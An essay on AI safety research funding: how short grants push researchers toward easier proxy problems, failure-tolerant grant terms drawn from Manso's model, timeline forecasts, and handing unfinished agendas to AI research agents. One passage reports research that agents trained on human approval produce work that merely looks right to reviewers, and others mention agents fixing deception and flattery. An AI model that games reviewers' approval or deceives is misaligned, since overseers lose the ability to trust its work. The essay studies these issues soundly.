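# Institutions that protect long-term AI safety research from short career deadlines

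## Career deadlines and the designs meant to lengthen them

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and remain under human control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a £27 million fund for this research with several partners, partly because methods that work on today's models may stop working on more capable ones. Some alignment questions take a few weeks to test, but others need long-horizon research, which may take several years to produce its main result, if it produces one at all, and can appear to have achieved little until then. One example is developing a mathematical theory of how AI models generalise from their training data.

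Many long-term AI safety researchers depend on grants, fellowships and jobs that come up for renewal within a year or two. Each researcher has a deadline for showing results in order to keep a post, a grant or a chance at the next one. Funders and research organisations have devised several ways to extend that deadline, from grants that continue despite early failure to institutes funded by their own endowments.

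### Who judges, when, and on what evidence

New safety researchers can face very short deadlines. MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs them with mentors, ran its autumn 2026 fellowship for ten weeks. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a final symposium. They can also apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which typically begins about two weeks after the main programme. Roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one, but the evidence of their ability is whatever they can produce in ten weeks. According to *Applying to MATS*, a guide to the summer 2026 programme, people from the wider safety community come to see the final posters, and some of them are presumably hiring.

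An established researcher usually answers to a grantmaker. In *How to apply*, its guidance for the 2025 round of the Alignment Project, AISI expected most projects to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* was based on even shorter projects of four to six months. Applicants had to show a feasible plan, a suitable track record and "clear, tangible outputs". AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the researcher has filed a milestone report, and at the end its staff check a final report against the agreed outcomes. These rules allow ambitious projects, and AISI's criteria include going beyond incremental improvement. But a theorist who spends five months finding out that an approach fails could struggle to show progress in the milestone reports.

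Private funders work on similar terms. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* offers to support multi-year projects but may pay for the longer ones in instalments that depend on progress. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main philanthropic funders, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance.

Grantmakers are also short of time. A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, enough to support dozens or hundreds of full-time people. Someone responsible for that many grants has little time to follow each grantee's reasoning in detail, and so probably relies heavily on papers, working demonstrations and the opinions of trusted colleagues.

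### The renewal arithmetic

Take a 12-month grant. The researcher has to apply for the next one well before the money runs out, because funders need time to decide. AISI's timetable allowed eight to ten weeks between the first deadline and a decision, with an agreement to sign after that, and Foresight aims for eight weeks. Add enough time to try a second funder if the first declines, and the application is due in about month 8. Writing it takes a few weeks, so usable results must exist by about month 7:

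12 months − 4 months for decisions and a fallback − 1 month for writing = 7 months.

The five months of overhead stay roughly fixed whatever the grant's length. A 24-month grant leaves 19 months to produce results. A six-month grant leaves one, so its renewal depends almost entirely on work done before it began. A project that needs two years to produce its first results needs a grant of about 29 months.

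A researcher who can do this calculation will not propose the two-year project. The loss is hard to see because the project never appears among the applications that panels and funders turn down.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, lists a grant of £186,017 to Timaeus in its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), with an award date of 2 February 2026. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how training data and a model's architecture determine the way the model generalises. This is about as clear an example of long-horizon research as the field has, but the grant lasts six months, at about £31,000 a month.

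ARIA also funds work for much longer than six months. The next quarter's edition of its *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists a 58-month grant to Stanford University for work on viral resilience and an amendment for Galois, a software verification company. ARIA had earlier committed about £177,000 to Galois, close to the size of the Timaeus grant, and in June 2026 it added £3.2 million and 26 months. A short first agreement can evidently be a trial that leads to something much longer. The edition lists no extension for Timaeus, but it includes only amendments worth more than half of the original sum, so a smaller one would not appear.

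Until the extension is granted, a grantee on the trial has only six months of funding, and the funder's plans can change in that time. The Timaeus grant belongs to a £59 million programme on mathematically verified AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency planned an £18 million award within that programme and offered up to five teams 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals, then cancelled the award in a "strategic pivot". In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, the chair calls redirecting money when things don't work out "the essence of good stewardship of public money". That is a reasonable view for a public agency, but it means grantees cannot plan on money that ARIA has yet to commit.

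Timaeus also had funders besides ARIA. It started in August 2023 with $143,000 from donors on Manifund, a charitable funding website, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. A year later it had about six months of money left. In its 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to cover eight months of work and scheduled its projects by the submission deadlines of three machine-learning conferences. It received $80,680. In January 2025, the month its earlier money was due to run out, it received two grants for operating expenses totaling $1,557,000, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025).

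Timaeus closed out the 2024 proposal in August 2026. It had dropped one of the four projects and never built the tool that another was supposed to produce, while the other two contributed to later papers. Timaeus blamed both the missing money and ordinary changes of priority in research, so the case does not isolate the effect of the deadline. The case also lends some support to short grants, since a series of them funded an unusual mathematical programme for about three years. But it is visible because Timaeus survived to report on it, which groups that fail to secure successive grants rarely do.

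### How a deadline produces a proxy problem

A proxy problem is an easier problem that a researcher works on in place of the one they meant to solve, often without noticing the change. Suppose a researcher wants to know how to oversee an AI system that could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. After two months, nothing has worked, so the researcher assumes for now that the sensors are reliable, which makes the problem tractable. By month seven, they have a clean result and a draft paper. In the renewal application, they describe that result, the only one they have, and propose to extend it. The funder pays for the extension. The temporary assumption now defines the next year's work, even though nobody decided to drop the original question.

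John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field has ended up on easier problems in something like this way. To show how selection contributes, he imagines two newcomers on short grants or training programmes. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, how to get a model to reveal what it knows, and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. She moves to another subject, or her funders see no output and stop. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so his funders keep paying. If this happens across a field, it fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters more than Alice's.

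The rest of the argument is about what Wentworth calls flinching. A researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to start on it, switches within seconds to something easier and justifies the switch later. A longer grant would help Alice stay in the field, but it is much less clear that it would stop anyone from flinching. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with far stronger technical training, roughly at the level of a physics postdoc, who can see how to approach the hard problems. If that diagnosis is right, longer grants for people without that ability will fund more work on proxy problems, at a slower pace.

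Alice and Bob are invented, and the essay doesn't count how many real researchers resemble them. One reviewer on the forum objected that much of what Wentworth criticises is correct prioritisation, because people should choose problems on which they can make progress. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The disagreement matters to anyone funding longer terms, since these are worth funding only when the deadline caused the switch to an easier problem. Funders can't easily tell from outside whether a researcher sensibly chose a solvable problem or drifted into working on a proxy.

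### The designs

The easiest change is to the grant contract. Under failure-tolerant terms, a funder sets a protected period during which it cannot end funding for lack of results, and commits not to punish poor early results. Economists who model incentives have given reasons to expect researchers to explore more untested approaches under such terms.

A multi-year fellowship supports researchers for long enough to pursue their own agenda. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for one, a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One of its tracks is a two-year staff post. MATS wants residents to take risks, though it also says that every resident will leave with a substantial body of reviewable work. For extensions to its shorter fellowship, MATS offers a stipend of $7,680 and another $8,000 in support each month, or about $188,000 over a full year.

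An institute can also protect its staff by holding its own money. Reserves are money in hand, and runway is how long they last at current spending. An endowment is invested capital whose returns fund the institution, ideally without using up the capital. A university host gives an institute an employer and an administration that will probably outlast any single grant, and in return the institute accepts the university's rules.

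A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a time-limited nonprofit run like a start-up to build one specified tool, dataset or method as a public good. It may have go/no-go points, which are dates set in advance when its backers assess the project and decide whether to continue it.

The last design is a protected team inside a larger organisation whose leaders promise the team control over its own research. Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that Timaeus has since joined, gives its research directors substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring success and computing needs, and that Coefficient Giving is its only funder at the start. Its teams therefore depend on Resolution's leaders and on one outside funder.

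In the table, figures beside an organisation's name come from individual programmes or agreements and are not averages. The sums for reserves and endowments are examples for an institute that spends $2 million a year.

| Design | Usual length | Usual cost | Who can end the funding early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-tolerant grant terms | Whatever protected term the contract sets | An ordinary grant, plus money spent on projects that an early review would have stopped | The funder, but not for poor results during the protected term |
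| Multi-year fellowship | 6–24 months at MATS | About $188,000 a year at the rates MATS offers for extensions | The programme that runs the fellowship, or its funders |
| Institute with reserves | Reserves divided by yearly spending | $6 million in hand for three years | The institute's board |
| Institute with an endowment | No fixed end | $50 million, if the institute spends 4% of its capital each year | The institute's board; heavy investment losses can also force cuts |
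| Institute with a university host | The length of the outside gift or grant, or longer if the university pays for permanent posts | Salaries and research costs, plus any overhead the university charges | The university, or a donor who pays in instalments |
| FRO | 25 and 36 months in two grants from ARIA | £7.7 million and £15.4 million for those grants | The funder, for instance at a go/no-go point |
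| Protected team in a larger organisation | As long as the leadership keeps its promise | A share of the parent's budget; Resolution has $160 million for all its teams, part of it conditional | The parent's leadership, or a funder on which the parent depends |

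## Deciding whether a project needs protection, and for how long

When a funder grants a protected term, it gives up the chance to stop a failing project and spend the money elsewhere. Many alignment projects don't need that protection. To find the ones that do, a funder can ask when the first informative result would come, whether the project can be split into parts that are each informative, and whether a company will do the work anyway. The funder can also use the answers to estimate roughly how long the term should be.

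### The test

An informative result is one that would change what the researchers or the funder do next, such as a proof that an approach cannot work. A published paper doesn't count if everyone would have carried on the same way without it. The funder should ask applicants when they expect an informative result and how the outcome would change their plans. Applicants who can't answer the second question have probably named a reporting milestone instead.

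Whether the deadline is a problem depends on when the first informative result is expected. If that is month five, a 12-month grant leaves enough time before renewal, even if the whole agenda takes ten years.

If the result would come too late for an ordinary grant, the next step is to try dividing the project into smaller parts. But the first part may be a proxy problem, like the oversight problem with reliable sensors, and solving it would give little evidence about whether the original problem is solvable. A better first part tests whatever is most likely to make the project fail.

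A funder should next find out whether a company will do the work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a good place to start because it lists the safety teams at the large AI companies with their publications. Resolution argued in its founding announcement that most safety research at these companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Resolution was recruiting and raising money for theory at the time, so a funder should also ask the companies.

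If the project still needs protection, the term is the time to the first informative result, plus the five months that renewal takes up, plus an allowance for delay. It doesn't have to cover the whole agenda, because the first informative result gives the funder something to judge.

### A theorem and a tool

One of Resolution's aims is to prove that training methods such as debate between AI systems, given enough training time and data, reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Theorists have proved similar guarantees for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks. Resolution's planned proofs would hold only under certain assumptions about training.

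For a project on debate, the first informative result would be a counterexample, or a theorem whose assumptions a real training run could roughly meet. Suppose the theorist expects this to take two years. Much of that time may be spent choosing definitions, which Resolution suggests could be the hardest part of mathematics, and a funder can learn very little from an unfinished set of definitions.

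One part of the project can be done separately, though. A debate is a game, and the theorem would describe its equilibrium, the state in which neither side gains by changing strategy. The theorem is of little use if training never reaches the safe equilibrium. Researchers could look for this problem in small models within a few months, on an ordinary grant. A bad result wouldn't rule out the project, but it would be a good reason to change the theorem before spending two years on it.

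A company is unlikely to do the work if Resolution is right about companies' priorities. The term would be about three years, allowing 24 months for the theorem, five for renewal and perhaps six for delay. The funder should also consider whether anyone would use the theorem. Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the most advanced models.

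The test gives a different result for a nonprofit that wants to build a software tool. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days. Suppose the nonprofit proposes a test environment for those failures. The first informative result would be a prototype that reliably reproduces one known failure, which might take four months to build. The team could then add other failures one at a time, and each would be useful by itself.

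A company might also build it first. Petri, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source framework for automated auditing, came from an AI company and is free for anyone to use. The nonprofit should ask whether others are already doing similar work before it starts, but it can do the work on a 12-month grant. The project may need a lot of money and a steady team, but that doesn't mean it needs permission to go years without results.

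There is also a case for starting such a tool later. The post *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares AI research to space travel, where a probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 with better engines. If AI keeps making programming faster, a team that starts a large tool next year could finish before a team that starts now. This argument doesn't apply to data that nobody can collect later. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from records of earlier generations. Someone has to make those records while the earlier models are still available.

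### If advanced AI arrives first

Work on a theorem that takes three years to prove is worth protecting only if the result will still matter when it is finished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, has said that the field works to a deadline, and ARIA cancelled its planned £18 million award because AI was moving so fast.

A funder can estimate how much more valuable a longer project's result must be to justify the wait. Suppose the chance that a result still matters falls by 15% a year. That chance is 0.85², or 72%, after two years and 0.85⁷, or 32%, after seven. If a two-year project and a seven-year project cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the seven-year result must be worth about 2.3 times as much, if it still matters, for the two to be equally good uses of money.

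The 15% is only an example, and forecasts made in 2026 support very different rates. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a result stops mattering once such AI exists, the chance that it still matters falls by roughly 30% to 60% a year. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. If that means an even chance within ten years, the fall is about 7% a year.

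| Yearly fall in the chance that a result matters | Chance after 2 years | Chance after 7 years | How much more the seven-year project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 86% | 60% | 1.4 times |
| 15% | 72% | 32% | 2.3 times |
| 30% | 49% | 8% | 6 times |
| 60% | 16% | 0.2% | 98 times |

The bottom row is more extreme than the forecast it is based on, which runs only to the end of 2027. If 2027 ended without such AI, the forecasters would presumably lower the rate for later years.

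A funder who can't choose between the forecasts should average the chances that a result will matter, not the rates. With half the weight on 7% and half on 60%, a result has a 51% chance of mattering after two years and a 30% chance after seven, so the seven-year project has to be worth only 1.7 times as much as the two-year one. Averaging the rates gives about 34%, which would wrongly require the seven-year project to be worth nearly eight times as much. Almost all of its value lies in the case where AI develops slowly, and in that case the wait reduces that value only a little.

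Recent forecasting errors are a reason to put more weight on the fast case. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected it to be slower. With 80% of the weight on the 60% rate, the seven-year project must be worth about 2.5 times as much as the two-year one, and nearly six times as much as one that pays off in six months. So short timelines are a strong reason to prefer work that pays off within months to a seven-year project, but a much weaker reason to prefer a two-year project to a seven-year one.

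These sums also leave out how much good the work would do in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing each scenario's probability together with the expected impact of work in it. In Wiblin's summary of the July interview, Ord accepts that work for short timelines has some advantages, since it is more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. He still rejects advising everyone to work only on projects that will produce results soon.

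Forecasts can change a lot during one protected term. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. By November, the whole team expected this to happen in 2027. If a funder reopened its grants after each of these updates, its researchers would be back on short deadlines. The funder would do better to choose the rate when it sets the term, and to write down then what events, if any, would justify ending the term early.

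### Handing unfinished work to AI researchers

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong forum post by Vladimir Nesov (2025), argues against the discount's assumption that unfinished work is worthless if AI arrives first. AI systems that can do alignment research will need something to work on. People can direct them to a line of research only if somebody has already made it clear enough to describe, and the better people understand it, the more precise their directions can be. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov concludes that it can be reasonable to work on problems that humans alone would need decades to make practical. The main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems and how they make decisions.

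Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, replied that short timelines probably still cut the usefulness of such work by a factor of ten. If, on that estimate, a project overtaken by AI keeps a tenth of the value it would have had if finished in time, then at a yearly fall of 60% the seven-year project has to be worth 2.4 times as much as the two-year one, instead of 98 times. If it keeps only a hundredth, it has to be worth about 14 times as much. On the fastest forecasts, the case for long-horizon research depends almost entirely on how much of its value remains after the hand-over, which nobody has measured.

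Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that the surviving value would be positive, because if agent foundations has started in the wrong direction, AI researchers who inherit it could entrench the error. Another of Charbel-Raphaël's objections was that the argument is suspiciously convenient for theorists who want to keep doing theory. That is fair, but it applies to most arguments researchers make for funding their own field.

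Other commenters asked who would direct the AI researchers. Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI companies will probably never give any of their agents' time to an agenda their leaders don't respect, so its supporters should work on its credibility now. John Wentworth disagreed, saying that at least one company would keep selling access to a nearly state-of-the-art model, so outsiders could run the research themselves. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would keep most of the computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis replied that they might stop selling their best models. Ruthenis has since proved partly right. According to Resolution, some of the most advanced models will now stay out of wide release for significant periods, and independent groups may need strong security to get access.

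### What AI agents can already take over

AI agents have already taken over one human research agenda. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI posed the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one. They scored methods by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, with 1.0 meaning the whole gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine AI agents reached 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

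This supports Nesov up to a point. The agents took up a problem that humans had left open, but it came with a score that a computer could calculate. Agent foundations has no comparable score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues add in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their technical post on the same study, that the field already has many more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, one more unfinished agenda may not add much.

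The August study by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on whether AI agents need human direction to do research. They gave agents ten known alignment failures to fix, such as deception and flattery of the user, each with several benchmarks. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

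Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from a human idea and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the human idea added nothing, which on its own counts against Nesov. But every run also began with a survey of the published literature, which apparently did a lot to decide where the agents went. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on flattery, the agents' score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, although that comparison rests on single runs. The agents also stayed close to what they read, and 98% of their methods for flattery built on the same earlier approach. This influence of published work is close to what Nesov predicted, and it also makes Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenched errors more serious.

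All of these failures happened in work that had benchmarks, but much of alignment research has none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that handing this research to AI could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval teaches an agent to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, and copies of one model will tend to share them. Ten papers that suggest a new system is safe are much weaker evidence than they seem if they all rest on the same wrong assumption. In most sciences later work would expose the error, but here the developer might by then have released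 a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among these hard-to-judge tasks. Human agendas are useful because they supply this direction, which people can't safely leave to the agents. When agents carry out an agenda, they can prove a theorem, and people or software can check the proof, but deciding whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system takes the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues distrust. Two of the paper's four authors later helped found Resolution, which is investing heavily in automation but admits that automation may not work in time.

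Tests of that judgement give mixed results. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that experiments can't settle. One model answered 98% of the multiple-choice questions on decision theory correctly, but the best models were well below the estimated ceiling at judging arguments. The researchers loosely expect models to start approaching that ceiling around August 2027. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models picked the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers, and most models were close to chance. But *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that when the research problem is fixed, models' efficiency in choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

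Bowkis and colleagues propose testing the hand-over directly by giving agents the notes and code from a project that humans have since completed, and comparing how well each continues it. The closest test so far is *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, which hid all but the main claim of each of four safety papers and asked seven models to predict the other experiments. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of seven for another, and newer models did no better than some older ones. Four papers is a small sample, and an agent could propose good experiments that the human authors never ran. Still, the result suggests that a funder shouldn't assume every agenda will be equally easy to hand over.

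### What the disagreement depends on

On a fast forecast, the hand-over justifies a seven-year project only if three conditions hold. Capable AI researchers must arrive while people can still check and correct their work, someone with enough computing power must choose to run them on the agenda, and several years of human work must give them something they couldn't reconstruct from the existing literature in a few days. The third condition gets little attention, and the results of Chen and colleagues make it look doubtful for problems with good benchmarks. It is more plausible in agent foundations, where the models are weaker judges and there is less literature to read.

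Stopping funding for such projects is justified only if we can be highly confident in the forecasts of fast progress, since even a modest chance of slow progress preserves much of a long project's value. The short projects funded instead must also be good ones that wouldn't have found funding anyway. Bowkis and colleagues' doubts about trusting AI with theory don't settle the matter. If AI can't be trusted with theory, unfinished theory is less useful to hand over to it, but it is also more important for humans to finish the work.

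A funder can prepare for both outcomes by changing what it asks researchers for during the term. One commenter on Nesov's post suggested that if AI help is coming soon, researchers should put the hardest part first and work out how somebody else could verify the approach. For the debate theorem, that would mean writing down early what a satisfactory theorem must show, which assumptions have already failed and why, and how to check a proposed proof against a real training run. Writing these notes would take perhaps a few weeks a year, and a human successor would need them too.

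## Setting grant terms that tolerate early failure

If a funder can end a three-year grant after a poor first year, the researcher has to plan for the first-year review and will probably choose work that looks good by then. How bold the research is therefore depends partly on how an early failure would affect the researcher.

The economist Gustavo Manso modeled this choice in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). The paper is mainly about company managers and entrepreneurs, but its reasoning also applies to a funder and a researcher.

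### A two-year example

In the model, a person works for two periods, treated here as years, and each year ends in success or failure. Each year the person can idle, use a known method (exploitation), or try a new one whose chance of success is uncertain (exploration). The employer sees the results but not which option the person chose. The new method is less likely than the known one to succeed at first, but a success with it is evidence that it is better.

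Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The new method is sound with probability 0.35. If it is sound it always succeeds, and otherwise it never does, so one trial settles the matter. A researcher who uses the known method in both years can expect 1.0 successes. An explorer tries the new method first, keeps it if it works and goes back to the known one if it fails:

0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 successes.

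Exploring is slightly better for the funder, even though about two times out of three the first year will produce nothing.

Suppose the researcher earns one unit for each success, and the funder dismisses anyone who fails in the first year. Trying the new method earns something only if it is sound, so its expected value is 0.35 × 2 = 0.70. The known method's expected value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The researcher therefore chooses the known method, and nobody finds out whether the new one was sound.

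If the funder instead pays only for success in the second year and dismisses nobody, a researcher who explores expects 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675, while one who plays safe expects 0.5, so the researcher explores. This contract changes both the timing of payment and the dismissal rule, and the table shows the two changes separately.

| | Funder pays for every success | Funder pays only for second-year success |
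|---|---|---|
| Dismissal after a failed first year | Explore 0.70, play safe 0.75 | Explore 0.35, play safe 0.25 |
| No dismissal | Explore 1.025, play safe 1.00 | Explore 0.675, play safe 0.50 |

Ending dismissals alone makes exploring the better choice, but only by 0.025, and that advantage would disappear if the new method took slightly more effort. Moving the reward to the second year has twice the effect of ending dismissals, so a funder who promises only to forgive failure leaves out the more effective change.

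Manso's model also assumes that the researcher is indifferent to risk. A real researcher, facing a 65% chance of dismissal with the new method and 50% with the known one, would probably favour the known method more strongly than these figures suggest.

A researcher who has more time to use a discovery can reasonably try methods that are less likely to be sound. In this example, a new method is worth trying over n years if its chance of being sound is at least 1/(n + 1), which is one in three over two years and one in six over five years.

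### What the model recommends

Manso's results support four terms: no penalty for early failure, a reward for late success, timely feedback and a commitment that the funder can't easily break.

The reward has to come late because a known method is more likely than a new one to succeed early. A funder who pays for early success is mostly paying people to use known methods. In Manso's best contract for exploration, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

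For some very long shots, the best contract even pays for early failure. An employer who can't see which method a researcher used has to infer it from the results. In the example, an explorer is 1.4 times as likely as a cautious researcher to succeed twice and 1.3 times as likely to fail in the first year, so two successes are better evidence of exploring. If the new method had only a one-in-four chance of being sound, both researchers would be equally likely to succeed twice, but the explorer would be 1.5 times as likely to fail early.

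Feedback matters because explorers need to know when to give up. If only the funder can tell whether the first year's work succeeded and doesn't tell the explorer, the explorer has to use the same method twice, which yields 0.70 successes instead of 1.025. Exploring is then much worse than the known method. Manso attaches no punishment to this feedback, because people who expect punishment go back to the known method.

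Commitment is the hardest of the four to provide. After a failed first year, a funder may find that its money would do more good elsewhere. A researcher who expects the funder to move the money will choose safe work from the start. Manso proves that no series of short contracts works as well as the best long one, and that sometimes no such series can produce exploration. This happens in the example if both methods take equal effort. A one-year contract can reward only that year's result, so the researcher has reason to use the known method if the funder pays for success and to idle if it pays for failure. The funder may therefore have to promise to keep people on even when it would later prefer to drop them.

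Manso's model has only one employer, whereas an alignment researcher also cares about what other employers and funders think. Suppose those others value a first-year success at one unit, whatever the researcher's own funder does. The late reward must then be worth at least 0.86 units to make exploring the better choice. If the funder promises a full unit but the researcher sees only an 80% chance that the funder will still exist to provide it, playing safe is worth more, at 0.90 units against 0.89 for exploring. So a tolerant funder can fail to change researchers' behaviour because they doubt that it will last.

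All of this is theory, though Manso cites some early evidence, including a finding that start-ups innovate more when their venture capitalists tolerate failure. The closest evidence on research grants comes from scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

### Writing the terms into a grant

Manso shows how a company could build its version of the contract from existing forms of executive pay, and each form has a rough equivalent in a grant.

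| Executive pay | Purpose in the model | Equivalent in a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Stock options that take years to vest | Reward late success | Renewal based on results at the end of the term |
| Resetting the price of options after a bad year | Give someone who failed early a reason to keep working | Freedom to change project |
| Golden parachute, a payment on dismissal | Soften the cost of failure | Phase-down, meaning funding that continues for a fixed time after a decision not to renew |
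| Entrenchment, which makes managers hard to dismiss | Make the promise of security believable | A protected term |

The project to prove a theorem about debate between AI systems needed a term of about three years. For that project, the clauses might read:

1. The grant lasts 36 months. The funder may end it early only for misconduct, misuse of money, or because the researcher has stopped working on the project.
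2. At month 12, two outside specialists read the work and send comments to the researcher. The funder may not change the payments because of those comments.
3. The researcher applies for renewal in month 34, and the funder decides by month 36 on the basis of what the researcher now knows about the original question. Failed attempts don't count against renewal. If the funder declines, it pays for six more months.
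4. The researcher may change the method or the immediate problem without permission, after sending the funder a one-page explanation.
5. Once a year, the researcher publishes a list of the approaches ruled out, with the reason each one failed and enough detail for someone else to check.

The first clause has little effect if the funder can ignore it. One solution is for the funder to pay the whole grant at the start to a university or another nonprofit, which then releases it monthly. A funder that can't pay in advance can give the power to end the grant to someone with less reason to use it. Manso describes a version of this in venture capital, where investors leave the decision to a partner who earns mainly from projects that succeed and so tends to keep projects going for longer than is efficient.

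The first review carries no penalty for the researcher, but it may still save them a year if a specialist notices at month 12 that a definition can't work.

The phase-down's six months of extra pay also let researchers wait until after a refusal to look for a second funder, so their usable results can come as late as month 33 instead of month 31. At the rates MATS offers for extensions, six months costs about $94,000. If the funder declines to renew half its grants, the phase-down adds about $47,000 to the expected cost of each one, or 8% of a three-year grant.

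The explorer in the example can return to the known method after a failure only if the grant allows a change of project. Otherwise, the researcher has to spend the second year on a method that the first year showed to be unsound, and exploring is again worth only 0.70 successes. A funder that wants more control could require its consent for large changes. ARIA's *Basic Research Grant Agreement* is stricter and requires written consent before any change to the project.

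The list of failed approaches gives the funder something to read in a year with no results. It can also save other researchers from repeating the work, since they benefit from a failure only if somebody writes it down. Manso notes that a team should explore more than a person working alone should, because everyone on the team can use what one member discovers.

### What alignment funders offer

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is this field's best-known statement of a funder's tolerance for failure. Open Philanthropy was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes would account for much of the good that philanthropy does and make up for many failures.

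Hits-based giving protects the funder better than it protects the researchers. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the funder has a 65% chance of at least one success. With 30 projects, the chance is 96%. Each researcher still has a 90% chance of failing. Hits-based giving only guides which projects to fund, so a funder can follow it and still refuse a second grant to everyone whose project fails. Later applicants would notice and propose projects that are more likely to succeed.

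Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months through its 2025 call for technical AI safety research. Grants for single projects would typically last six months to two years. The call covered 21 research areas. Coefficient Giving set a "high bar" for three of them, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems, and encouraged applicants who had a choice to propose work in other areas. Most of the topics it favoured were experiments on language models.

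That is a surprising list for a funder with this history. This may be partly because Coefficient Giving's staff couldn't judge every field equally well, and they acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas they knew. A funder can also set a high bar for moonshots and still accept failure, by being patient with the few it chooses.

Coefficient Giving has been bolder with organisations. The same call offered general support to existing research groups and, with a higher bar, money to start new ones. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, and its later $160 million grant to Resolution supports theoretical work. Coefficient Giving seems to make most of its long-term bets through organisations, whose leaders decide how patient to be with their staff. A theorist applying alone for three years of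 funding would be asking for more than the usual term, possibly in one of the areas with a high bar.

Individual researchers and small teams could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. In its first round of 2025, the fund took applications until 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay most of the money by 30 April. At one point that year, it couldn't make grants that ran past 31 August. If that limit applied to the first round, a grantee paid at the end of April would have had four months before the grant ended, less than the five months a renewal takes.

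The fund has closed, and the Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Even a funder that intends to reward late success can't do so after it closes, though a successor could honour its promise.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of recommenders judges applications in separate rounds. A good relationship with the fund may help, but a grant in one round doesn't commit the fund to another in the next.

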